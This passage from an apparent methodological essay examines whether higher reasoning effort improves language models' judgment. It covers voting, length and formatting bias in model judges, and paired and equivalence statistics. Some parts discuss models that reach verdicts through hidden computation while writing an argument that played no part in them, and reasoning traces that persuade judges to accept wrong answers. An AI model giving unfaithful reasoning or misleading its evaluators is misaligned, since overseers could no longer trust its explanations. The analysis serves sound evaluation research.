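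This is a serious limitation on conceptual questions. A model that misreads Aunt Dahlia's first premise will probably do so in most of its attempts, and a majority vote would then make the mistake more likely. When the model gives ratings, experimenters can average them instead, but averaging reduces only the random error, not any bias the ratings share.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Comparing methods at equal token counts matters most clearly when a model criticizes its own work. A single solution might take 300 tokens, while three rounds of criticism and rewriting might take 1,600. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared several such methods with voting on 150 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, using models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. He counted every token a method generated, including critiques and discarded drafts, and compared its accuracy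 with that of voting with the same number of tokens.

No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In all 18 comparisons where the model inspected its own output, the method scored lower than voting. Ten of those differences were significant within their own group of tests, but only two remained significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons. The consistent direction is more convincing than any individual result, though the comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same questions.

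An earlier study by other researchers reached a similar conclusion with larger models, but it used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no margins of error. Mirzaei's experiment supports that conclusion more rigorously, but only for small models solving mathematics problems.

In one test, Mirzaei held computation almost exactly fixed. The model wrote eight solutions, and he compared asking it to choose the best with voting, which takes the most common answer. For the smallest model, voting was better by 8.0 points on one benchmark and 11.3 on the other. For the largest, it was better by only 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be chance. Larger models are apparently better at judging their own solutions, so these results shouldn't be extended to today's leading models. Rewriting was still worse than voting at the largest size, by 3.6 to 10.1 points.

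Mirzaei also found that a method can fail unnoticed. In Reflexion, the model reflects and tries again only if it rates its answer wrong. The smallest model rated all its answers correct, so it never reflected. Someone who looked only at its score would have mistaken that score for evidence about reflection.

These experiments compare voting with self-criticism, not with one long trace from a model trained to reason. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) come closer to that second comparison in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*. They tested three small reasoning models on two sets of competition problems and concluded that extending a single trace is not the best use of computation, but their detailed results give voting little support. They compared one long trace with a vote among three or five shorter traces that used the same total budget. The long trace scored higher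 in 21 of the 30 comparisons, the vote scored higher in six, and the two tied in three.

| Qwen3-8B, first set of problems | One long trace | Vote among three |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 tokens | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| 12,000 tokens | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| 24,000 tokens | 66.7% | 63.3% |

Each problem in this set is worth 3.3 points, so the differences in the table come to one to three problems. The overall count favors long traces, but it isn't decisive either. A program extracted the answers before counting votes, and the researchers suspect it missed some because of their formatting. The models could also exceed their token budgets, so the methods may not have used equal numbers of tokens. The researchers got better results by having the model read its attempts and write a combined answer. With 24,000 tokens, this raised Qwen3-8B's score to 80.0%.

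Whether voting beats a long trace also depends on how the experimenter lengthens the trace. In the study described earlier where parallel traces did much better at 16,000 tokens, the researchers extended the single trace by appending "Wait". This can cause overthinking. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) used the same technique and found that beyond about 7,000 tokens, models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. It would be fairer to compare voting with a trace that the model ended by itself.

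Wang and colleagues let models without reasoning training use very large amounts of computation for voting, revising and other methods, but these models still fell well behind models trained to reason. For the reasoning models, voting generally did as well as more elaborate methods or better. Comparing differently trained models doesn't show what a longer trace adds to a given model, but the gap makes it unlikely that reasoning models owe their whole advantage to extra attempts.

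### Does it matter whether the reasoning is in words?

Someone might object that these distinctions don't matter. If extra computation makes a model's answers more accurate, the model has improved, whether it used the computation to write an argument or to process dots. Brauer and colleagues' results strengthen this objection. Kimi K2 retrieved two facts and added them without writing anything down, and it would be strange to deny that this was a kind of reasoning just because nobody could read it.

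The objection is right about accuracy. If a model scores higher against an independent target, it gives more correct answers, whatever caused the improvement. Likewise, if filler made a model's ratings of arguments agree more closely with those of blinded experts, that would be evidence of better judgment on those arguments, even without a written explanation.

But the objection doesn't support the claim that the written reasoning caused the improvement, and people often rely on that claim when they decide how to use a model. If filler works as well as a written trace, generating the trace wastes time, because a model can process inserted filler faster than it can write. If the words matter, it makes sense to improve them, for example by adding worked examples to the prompt. The cause also affects which tasks are likely to benefit. Filler might help a model compare many considerations at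 once but do little for an argument with a long chain of steps.

Written reasoning matters most when there is no answer key. A reader who can't check a model's verdict on an ethical question can still check the argument for it, but that is useful only if the verdict depends on the argument. A model that reached its verdict through hidden computation could write a sound argument that played no part in the verdict, or a poor argument for a good verdict. Decoding the model's internal states can only partly substitute for written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate steps were single numbers or names, and they don't claim their method would recover anything more complex, such as the weight a model gave to an objection.

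This could become a bigger problem because some researchers are deliberately moving reasoning out of words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes an attempt to make reasoning more efficient by training models to reason in special tokens that have no meaning in ordinary language. A model trained this way might judge arguments very well, but we could only find out by testing its verdicts.

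## Evaluators that favour longer answers

An essay or an assessment of a moral argument usually has no answer key, so researchers test a model's judgment by asking people, or another language model, which of two answers is better. But extra computation can change how an answer reads as well as what it concludes. If the evaluator treats length, fluency or visible effort as a sign of quality, the score can rise while the judgment stays the same.

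Suppose a model's high-effort answers are no better than its low-effort ones, but are longer in 90% of pairs and shorter in the rest. Suppose also that an evaluator who sees no difference in quality picks the longer answer 65% of the time. High effort then wins 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 62% of the comparisons. Over 500 pairs, chance would almost never produce a result so far above 50%, and a larger sample would make the false conclusion that high effort improves the answers look more secure.

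A longer answer can also deserve its higher score. At low effort, a model might say only that an objection to an argument is mistaken. If at high effort it also explains the mistake correctly, the second answer is better. But a wrong verdict deserves no more credit for being defended at length. Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing of value. It can be hard to tell whether the text adds value, because an example that an expert doesn't need may help a beginner.

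### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

People can become more confident in an answer because its explanation is longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had three older models answer exam or trivia questions and then explain the answers they had already chosen. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The researchers then asked 179 people to estimate the probability that each answer was right.

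Because the model had already chosen its answer, a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate. Readers were still more confident after long explanations than after short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25. The ratings were therefore 25 times more probable if length made a difference than if it made none, though the Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of the difference. The long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the versions without an explanation, while guessing would give 0.5.

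Most participants couldn't check the answers themselves. Those given exam questions also answered them after reading the model's answers. When their answers differed from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Specialists would probably be harder to sway. But participants did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. In a reanalysis limited to ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

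### Padding, completeness and formatting

Model judges vary in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on two kinds of answer pairs to separate the effect of padding from that of completeness. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was a version of it cut to roughly 40% of its length.

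For the expanded pairs, he took the share of pairs in which the model chose the longer answer and subtracted the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, so all three favored padding. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, which means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one across 50 pairs, a difference that could be chance.

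All five judges chose the complete answer over the cut one at least 88% of the time. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100%, so the test also needed pairs in which the shorter answer was better.

Formatting affected most of the judges more than padding did. Four of the five strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Controlling for length but not formatting could therefore leave the larger bias in place.

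Long answers can also make judges less accurate without biasing them in either direction. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the accuracy of four strong judges generally fell as outputs got longer on three of six datasets, but showed no such consistent pattern on the other three.

### Persuasion by visible reasoning

Showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer gives it more evidence, but can also persuade it to accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges whether they were certain that an answer was correct, with and without the reasoning trace that led to it. The table shows how often four judges accepted wrong answers to short factual questions, recalculated as a share of all wrong answers.

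| Judge | Answers by Qwen3-8B, without → with trace | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1, without → with trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

After reading traces written by Qwen3-8B, the weak judge accepted far more wrong answers, while two of the strong judges accepted far fewer. DeepSeek-V3.1's traces misled every judge. Tu and colleagues suggest that these traces looked plausible and well structured even when the answer was wrong.

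Being more selective also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reject more of the right answers, 44% instead of 9% with Qwen3-8B's traces. Its overall accuracy still rose, from 75.8% to 84.0%, because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. If half the answers had been right, the same error rates would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%.

Length alone does not explain why the traces were persuasive. The researchers made Qwen3-8B's traces longer but less coherent by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences at the start, such as one about the Earth's orbit. GPT-4o's acceptance rate then fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. The judges also had to give their verdicts without reasoning first. Reasoning often makes model judges more accurate, so judges that could reason first might have accepted fewer of the bad traces.

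### When the benefit depends on the judge

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by reasoning models with stories by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. All the stories were 400 to 600 words long and came without reasoning traces. Seven students chose between the two stories in each of 60 pairs, without knowing which model had written which. A panel of model judges scored each story on five qualities, including empathy and engagement. The judges' average score favored the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs, but only 55.2% of the students' votes did.

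These two figures do not necessarily conflict. If 55% of readers preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that always predicted the majority's choice would pick that story all 60 times. The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence of a problem with the judges. The judges favored the reasoning model, R1, in 19 of 20 pairs, although it received only 42.9% of the readers' votes. However, the 95% interval for the readers' votes, from 33.7% to 50.9%, includes an even split.

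Readers also often disagreed with each other. Any two of them made the same choice 53.8% of the time on average, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the readers did not provide a clear standard for the judges to match. The judges gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences, but readers also tended to prefer the reasoning model's story when its sentences were shorter, so the judges' preference is not necessarily a bias.

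Most of these comparisons were between different models, but GPT-5 wrote stories at two effort settings. At its automatic setting, GPT-5 received 60.0% of the readers' votes against GPT-4o. At high effort it received 62.9%, a difference of four votes out of 140. The judges favored GPT-5 in every pair at both settings, and their average margin was almost the same. Neither result is good evidence that high effort improved the stories.

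### Statistical control for length

In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a model answers 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares its answers with those of a baseline model. The baseline would score 50% against itself. Its score rose to 64.3% when researchers told it to give as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were the same length as the baseline's. They used a logistic regression, which can be written as:

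log-odds of winning = *A* + *B* × tanh((*L* − *L*₀)/*s*) + *C*

*A* is the model's general advantage over the baseline. *L* and *L*₀ are the lengths of the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences, and *B* measures how strongly length affects the result. *C* adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less as the gap grows. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero, keep the model and instruction terms, and average the predicted chances of winning.

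Suppose *A* is 0.2, *B* is 0.8, *C* is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the log-odds are 0.2 + 0.61 = 0.81, which corresponds to a 69% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2 and the chance of winning is 55%.

The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. The baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% as the instructions about length changed. AlpacaEval's ranking of models also agreed more closely with that of Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, with a correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94. But the voters may favor long answers too, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the bias has gone.

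Correcting for length can also remove real improvements. Suppose a model at high effort finds a sound additional objection on half the questions and spends 100 words on it, while its other answers match the low-effort ones in length and quality. An unbiased judge prefers the answers with the extra objection every time and splits evenly on the rest, so high effort wins 75% of the comparisons. It wins only 50% when the answers are equally long, so the length-controlled score would be about 50%, and the improvement would disappear even though the judge had no bias to correct.

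Correcting for length can also make a bad set of answers look good. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected score was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the failures to length and raised the score to 25.9%. The published method includes a penalty on large length effects, which reduced the score to 12.2%.

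If the high-effort answers in an experiment are always longer by about the same amount, there are no comparisons at equal length, so the regression can't separate the model's advantage from the effect of length. In the worked example, *A* = 0.2 with *B* = 0.8 fits the 69% win rate exactly as well as *A* = 0.81 with *B* = 0, but the corrected score would be 55% in the first case and 69% in the second.

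Researchers still use this regression, as in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Play Favorites* (2025) gives each judge its own length term, which makes sense because Soumik's judges differed so much. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the requested length could still move one model's length-controlled score between 23% and 29%. It instead proposes stating the desired length in the instruction, which makes the comparison fairer but prevents a model from giving a longer answer when it has more content to include.

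Two other studies try to separate length from content, which a word count alone cannot do. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tests the effects of an answer's "information mass" and its desirability separately. *Penalizing Length* (2025) tests automatic measures of translation quality by adding correctly translated content and, separately, by making the same content wordier.

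### Changing what the evaluator sees

An experimenter can hide the reasoning trace and show only the final answer. This prevents the trace from influencing the evaluator, but the answers may still differ in style, as the stories did. Hiding the trace also removes evidence that a capable evaluator could use to find a mistake.

Scoring only the decision is a stronger safeguard. If a model rates a critique 0.9 and the experts rated it 0, the quality of the model's prose doesn't affect its score. But this requires a target to compare the decision with, and it gives full credit to a model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason. Without a target, an evaluator can be badly wrong even when it sees no reasoning, as when Qwen3-8B accepted half of its own wrong answers.

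Another option is to have someone rewrite both answers to the same length before the evaluator compares them. This works well when the longer answer is only repetitive. But if it contains four good considerations and the limit leaves room for two, the rewriter has to decide which ones matter, which takes the same judgment the experiment is meant to measure. A rewriter who expands the shorter answer may add arguments the model never made. If the rewriter is a model, it may also give both answers the same fluent style and hide differences in clarity. Someone who doesn't know which effort setting produced each answer would have to check that the rewrites kept the original content.

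### Testing the evaluator

An experimenter can pad a weak answer and see whether the evaluator's rating rises. Suppose high effort raises the average rating from 0.40 to 0.50, and padding the low-effort answers to the same length raises it to 0.48. Length could then account for most of the apparent benefit. An evaluator unaffected by one kind of padding may still be vulnerable to others. Tu and colleagues' judges were less likely to accept answers with irrelevant sentences, but accepted far more wrong answers when the reasoning was coherent. A harder test would expand a mistaken answer with relevant, confident arguments for the same mistake, like Claude Opus 4's long assessment of the objection to Aunt Dahlia's argument.

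Checking evaluators against known answers measures bias more directly. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge with 80% accuracy in the first case and 60% in the second has a bias of 20 percentage points. Its overall accuracy is 76% if the better answer is longer in 80% of the test pairs, but 70% if it is longer in half of them. The same study found that judges of answers about images were more than 65% accurate when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but barely better than chance when it was wrong in half.

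The test also needs enough wrong answers. On a set of school mathematics problems where 94% of the answers were right, showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised its accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it accepted 99% of the answers. On 140 harder problems, half of them answered correctly, showing it the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

Even a balanced test may not predict how an evaluator will behave on conceptual questions. The story judges' scores correlated at 0.646 with human ratings on an earlier set of stories, but the quality gaps in that set were larger, and the researchers had used the same ratings to select the judges. An evaluator may ignore confident prose when it can check a calculation, but rely on such prose when it assesses a moral argument it can't check. A test closer to conceptual questions would use arguments that several experts have rated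 independently, and it would expose a judge that overrates weak critiques, as the untrained Qwen model did. But the expert ratings can have the same bias if the experts knew which answers came from high effort, or if they also found the longer answers more impressive.

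## Designing a test that could support the claim

A single experiment could combine expert-rated judgment questions with a formal control, filler tokens and matched computation, though none of the experiments described so far does. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a certain model judges philosophical arguments better at high effort than at low effort.

### Questions and conditions

In the judgment task, the model reads a philosophical position and two critiques of it, then says which critique is stronger. At least two experts have independently rated each critique. The experimenter uses only pairs that every expert ranked in the same order, with a gap of at least 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. The two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument would qualify. Each choice is either right or wrong, so nobody has to grade the model's prose.

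The formal tasks are hard logic problems and checkable questions about the same philosophical texts, such as which premise a critic is attacking. The model answers every question under five conditions, whose token counts are invented for this example.

| Condition | Tokens per question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 600 | Baseline |
| High effort | 4,200 | Shows whether the setting changes accuracy |
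| Low effort, then filler | 600 of reasoning and 3,600 of filler | Shows what extra computation does without extra words |
| Majority vote among seven low-effort attempts | 4,200 | Shows what extra chances do |
| Low effort again | 600 | Shows how much scores change by chance |

The filler comes after the low-effort reasoning, so this condition differs from the baseline only in the extra tokens. Seven is odd, so a vote between two options can't tie. The experimenter sets the number of attempts from a pilot and reports how many tokens each condition actually used. The test probably needs an open model, because most commercial services don't let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning.

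The repeated baseline follows *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), which measured whether fine-tuning on harmful advice changed how models behave. The study first compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. It also trained models on known amounts of harmful data to find out how small a change the test could detect. The equivalent here is a positive control for the judgment questions, such as running them once with a clearly stronger model.

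Kaplan's results also show why the filler condition is worth the effort. When his fine-tuned model reasoned before answering, most of the change caused by the harmful training no longer showed in its answers. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to have about half that effect, though he considers that estimate less certain. So a reasoning phase can change a model's answers even when it contains only meaningless text.

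### Decisions to make before the results

Before running the model, the experimenter fixes the expert ratings and the rule a program will use to extract the model's choices. The extraction rule can affect the results more than anything being tested. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's responses to school mathematics problems, and its measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

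The token limit should be high enough for at least 99% of runs to finish in every condition of the pilot. Unfinished runs count as wrong in the main analysis, and the experimenter reports how many there were. The experimenter also needs a rule for retries. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) retried any response with an invalid format at least ten times before giving it a zero in *Deep Research Bench*, FutureSearch's benchmark of web research tasks. That is reasonable, but a condition that produces more invalid responses also gets more fresh attempts.

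The experimenter drops a question only if someone who hasn't seen the results finds it faulty, and then drops it from every condition. If the experimenter selects hard questions by keeping those the model got wrong at low effort, the model will do better on them next time even at low effort, because some of the errors were bad luck. The runs used to choose questions must therefore be separate from the runs in the comparison.

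If the study also scores the model's explanations, the experimenter should first test the evaluator on padded answers, and discard its scores if padding alone raises them by more than a stated amount.

Finally, the experimenter decides the order of the tests. The main comparison, between high and low effort on the judgment questions, comes first. If high effort scores significantly higher, the experimenter compares it with filler, and if it scores significantly higher again, with the vote. Stopping at the first nonsignificant result limits the chance of any false positive to 5% without requiring a stricter threshold for each test.

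### Why every condition gets the same questions

If a model answers different questions at low and high effort, the high-effort questions might just be easier. A large sample reduces this problem, but using the same questions at both effort levels removes it. The comparison then depends only on the questions the model answers correctly at one level and incorrectly at the other.

Results from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research and forecasting agents, show how much pairing helps. On its leaderboard of 2,386 forecasting questions, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error score of 0.132 (95% interval 0.125 to 0.139) and Muse Spark 1.3 had 0.141 (0.134 to 0.148). When the models are compared question by question, the difference of 0.009 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, even though the two intervals overlap.

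For a paired test, the number of questions needed is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / *g*²

where *d* is the share of questions on which the two conditions differ in correctness and *g* is the gain to detect. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. If the conditions differ on 20% of questions and the gain is three points, the result is 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.0009, or about 1,740 questions.

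With separate questions for each condition and accuracy *p*, the number per group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *g*²

Near 50% accuracy, the unpaired design needs 7.84 × 0.50 / 0.0009, or about 4,360, questions per group. That is 8,720 in all, five times as many as the paired design needs.

In the paired design, a three-point gain means that the conditions differ on about 348 of the 1,740 questions, with high effort right on 200 and low effort right on 148. If effort made no difference, each of the 348 questions would be equally likely to favor either condition, and a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version of this test, called McNemar's test, to check whether compressing a model has damaged it.

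The 20% figure is a guess that the pilot should check. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*). Near 50% accuracy, that would be 25%, which raises the requirement to about 2,180 questions. But two settings of one model may differ less often than two models do. In the study described earlier, 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 89 outcomes (15%) changed when it went up one effort level.

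### Repeated answers and related questions

New judgment questions take a lot of work because two experts have to rate every critique, while extra answers from the model are easy to generate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) distinguishes variation due to the choice of questions from variation between a model's answers to the same question. Averaging several answers reduces only the second kind, but Wang found that the second kind is typically larger. If it accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20 in the example, four answers per question in each condition reduce the total to 0.05 + 0.15/4 = 0.0875. The experiment then needs only about 760 questions, although the voting condition needs 28 attempts at each one.

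Miller advises against trying to get stable results with less computation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it can change the model's average score. It can also turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which averaging more answers per question does not remove.

Repeating the whole test a few times does not replace a question-by-question analysis. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of where extended reasoning fails, compared two conditions using three runs of each. Three runs on the same questions can show how much a model's total score varies between runs, but not how much the result would change with other questions. The study acknowledges that a paired test on its 5,000 individual problems would have been stronger and needed no more answers from the model.

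Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Five critiques of one position form ten pairs, but a model that misunderstands the position may get most of them wrong. The analysis should therefore treat each position as a cluster, for example by resampling whole positions when calculating the interval. Kaplan does the same with his six paraphrases of each question. If every position contributes six pairs, and the effects of high effort on pairs from the same position have a correlation of 0.2, the experiment needs 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2 times as many questions, or about 3,480 pairs from 580 positions.

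Ignoring clusters of related questions can make a result look much more precise than it is. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the margin of error for a model's score, so the questions gave only about as much precision as a thousand independent ones. The effect on a paired difference may be smaller, because difficult passages tend to lower scores in both conditions.

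### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Suppose the experimenter has only 300 independent questions. High effort corrects 33 errors and introduces 27, a net gain of two percentage points with a 95% interval from −3 to +7. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are still compatible with a worthwhile gain of seven points. The experimenter therefore can't conclude either that high effort helped or that it made no difference.

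No statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter, once researchers have defined how large an effect would matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the test's limits on the smallest effect of interest. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with back pain say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, when their rating changes by 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale. In the effort experiment, three points might be the smallest gain that would justify paying for seven times as many tokens.

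The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3 points. With 1,900 questions, 195 corrected errors and 185 new ones, the gain is 0.5 points and the interval runs from −1.2 to +2.2. The experimenter can then say that high effort changed accuracy by less than three points on questions like these. If high effort did raise the formal scores, this is good evidence that the extra computation had little effect on the model's judgment.

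About 1,900 questions are needed for an 80% chance of passing this test when the true difference is zero:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × *d* / *m*²

where *m* is the margin, here 0.03. Singh's planning tables use 0.84 in place of 1.28, which gives about 1,370 questions but only a 60% chance of success, because the estimate has to stay clear of both limits. The smaller number is enough for a one-sided claim, that high effort does not help by three points or more, which leaves open whether it does harm. If high effort really helps by one point, showing that its effect is within three takes about 3,100 questions.

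Researchers often don't state a numerical margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had done so. Calculating the margin from the results is weaker, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) notes about its own analysis. The result rules out effects larger than the calculated bound, but nobody has argued that smaller effects are negligible.

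A very large sample can make a gain statistically significant even when it is too small to matter. With 20,000 questions, a one-point gain in the effort experiment would be clearly significant but also clearly within the three-point margin. It would be best described as real but too small to justify the extra computation. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reports how tightly the data bound the effect.

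### FutureSearch's effort comparison

FutureSearch also ran models at several effort levels on a later version of Deep Research Bench, with more than 150 tasks. *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (Mühlbacher, 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 49.6% at low effort, 48.6% at medium and 48.1% at high, while the cost per task rose from $0.25 to $0.39. Mühlbacher concludes that more effort made GPT-5 worse and calls the drop a three-point penalty, but his table shows a drop of 1.5 points, about 3% of the low-effort score.

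He gives no confidence intervals, and they can't be calculated from the averages alone. On 150 tasks, 1.5 points is little more than two tasks. If every task were scored right or wrong and 20% of them changed between low and high effort, the 95% interval would be about seven points either way. Many of the tasks give partial credit, which probably makes the real interval narrower. If the differences between each task's two scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the interval would be nearly five points either way. A drop of 1.5 points would be significant only if that standard deviation were below 0.1. Two tasks changing between right and wrong would push it above that, even if every other score stayed the same.

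GPT-5's scores fell steadily from low to high effort, but three scores in random order would do that one time in six. The decline also doesn't hold across all four effort levels, since FutureSearch's June 2026 leaderboard gives GPT-5 48.9% at minimal effort, below its score at low effort. Such scores can also change over time. Claude Opus 4.6's score at low effort went from 53.1% in February to 51.4% in June, a larger change than GPT-5's whole drop, though FutureSearch may have changed the tasks, since the later version has 169. For Gemini 3 Flash, even the order changed. Minimal effort scored half a point higher than low effort in FutureSearch's *LLM Cost vs. Accuracy* and 0.8 points lower in June.

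A follow-up, Mühlbacher's *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini* (2026), divides models into those that effort helps, those it hurts and those for which it is irrelevant. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain of 4.5 points is the best candidate for a real effect, but its interval would still just include zero if the standard deviation were 0.3. The paper classes effort as irrelevant for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 54.9% at low effort and 54.8% at high. This is a claim of equivalence, but under the same assumption the 90% interval runs from about −4 to +4, which doesn't rule out a useful gain. By June, GPT-5.5 had scored 48.7% at low effort and 54.0% at high, so the pattern in the title may not extend to newer GPT models.

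The scores do support the modest conclusion that nobody has shown a benefit from running GPT-5 at high effort on these tasks. That is a good reason to save the money, so Mühlbacher's practical advice is better supported than his claim of harm. Calculating paired intervals from the individual task scores would show whether any of the larger differences is real, without new runs.

### From results to claims

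In the table, "judgment accuracy" means the change in accuracy on the judgment questions from low to high effort. A change counts as a rise or fall only if its interval excludes zero. The claims are the five distinguished at the start, from the output claim to the judgment claim.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens do not increase on the judgment questions | None about extra reasoning, because the setting did not produce any |
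| Tokens increase, but the interval for judgment accuracy includes both zero and a gain of three points | Output claim; the effect on judgment is unknown |
| Evaluators prefer the high-effort explanations, but judgment accuracy does not rise | Output claim; the explanations are more appealing |
| Formal accuracy rises, and judgment accuracy changes by less than the margin | High effort makes no important difference to this model on these judgment questions, although it helps on formal ones |
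| Both formal and judgment accuracy change by less than the margin | This setting makes no important difference on these questions; whether reasoning could help remains open |
| Judgment accuracy rises, but high effort does not beat filler or the vote | Correctness claim; computation or extra chances may explain the gain |
| Judgment accuracy rises, and high effort beats both filler and the vote | Reasoning claim, for this model and this kind of question |
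| The same result holds across many kinds of judgment task and several models | Judgment claim |
| Judgment accuracy falls, and nearly all runs finished | High effort harms this model's accuracy on these questions |
| Judgment accuracy rises on some kinds of question and falls on others | A separate claim for each kind, if the experimenter planned to test them separately; otherwise a hypothesis for a new test |
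| Judgment accuracy rises, but the Brier score gets worse | More correct answers, with less reliable confidence |

An average can hide mixed results. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behavior and found that the overall score didn't change, although two of the seven clearly had. He then wrote new questions for those two and based his reported results only on the new questions. An experimenter who finds that high effort helps with ethics but not with decision theory should likewise retest ethics on new questions and report only those results, because with enough categories, one will usually show a gain by chance.

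### How many tasks and models a general claim needs

A large sample of one kind of question supports a precise claim about that kind of question. NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general, which is always less certain. Judgment is broader than either, and extra computation may affect philosophical critiques, forecasts and clinical cases differently. Testing more critiques won't show how it affects forecasts.

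The calculation for the number of questions also works for the number of task types. Suppose high effort raises accuracy by an average of three points, and the gain has a standard deviation of four points across types of judgment task. Even with unlimited questions of each type, an 80% chance of detecting the average gain requires 7.84 × 4² / 3², or about 14 types. No published effort comparison uses nearly that many. If the standard deviation were only one point, two or three types would seem to be enough, but estimating how much the gain varies takes more than three.

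A general claim about language models also requires testing enough independent models. If effort made no difference and each model were equally likely to improve or get worse, five models would all move in the same direction one time in 16, and six models one time in 32. The smallest study that could pass a two-sided sign test at the 5% level would therefore have six independent models, all of which improve. Models from one family share much of their training, so they don't count as independent. Until someone has run such a study, researchers should specify the model, the settings and the kind of question when they make a claim.

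### Will strict gates miss small improvements?

Real improvements will often fail this test. If high effort raises judgment accuracy by one point, the experiment with 1,740 questions has only about a 15% chance of finding a significant gain. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 15,700 questions. Requiring several results at once lowers the chance of success further. If high effort has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three. The later tests are also harder to pass, because filler may account for part of the gain. If filler provides half of a three-point gain, showing that the written reasoning provides the rest takes about 7,000 questions.

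One point can matter, too. Over a million decisions, it means 10,000 more correct ones.

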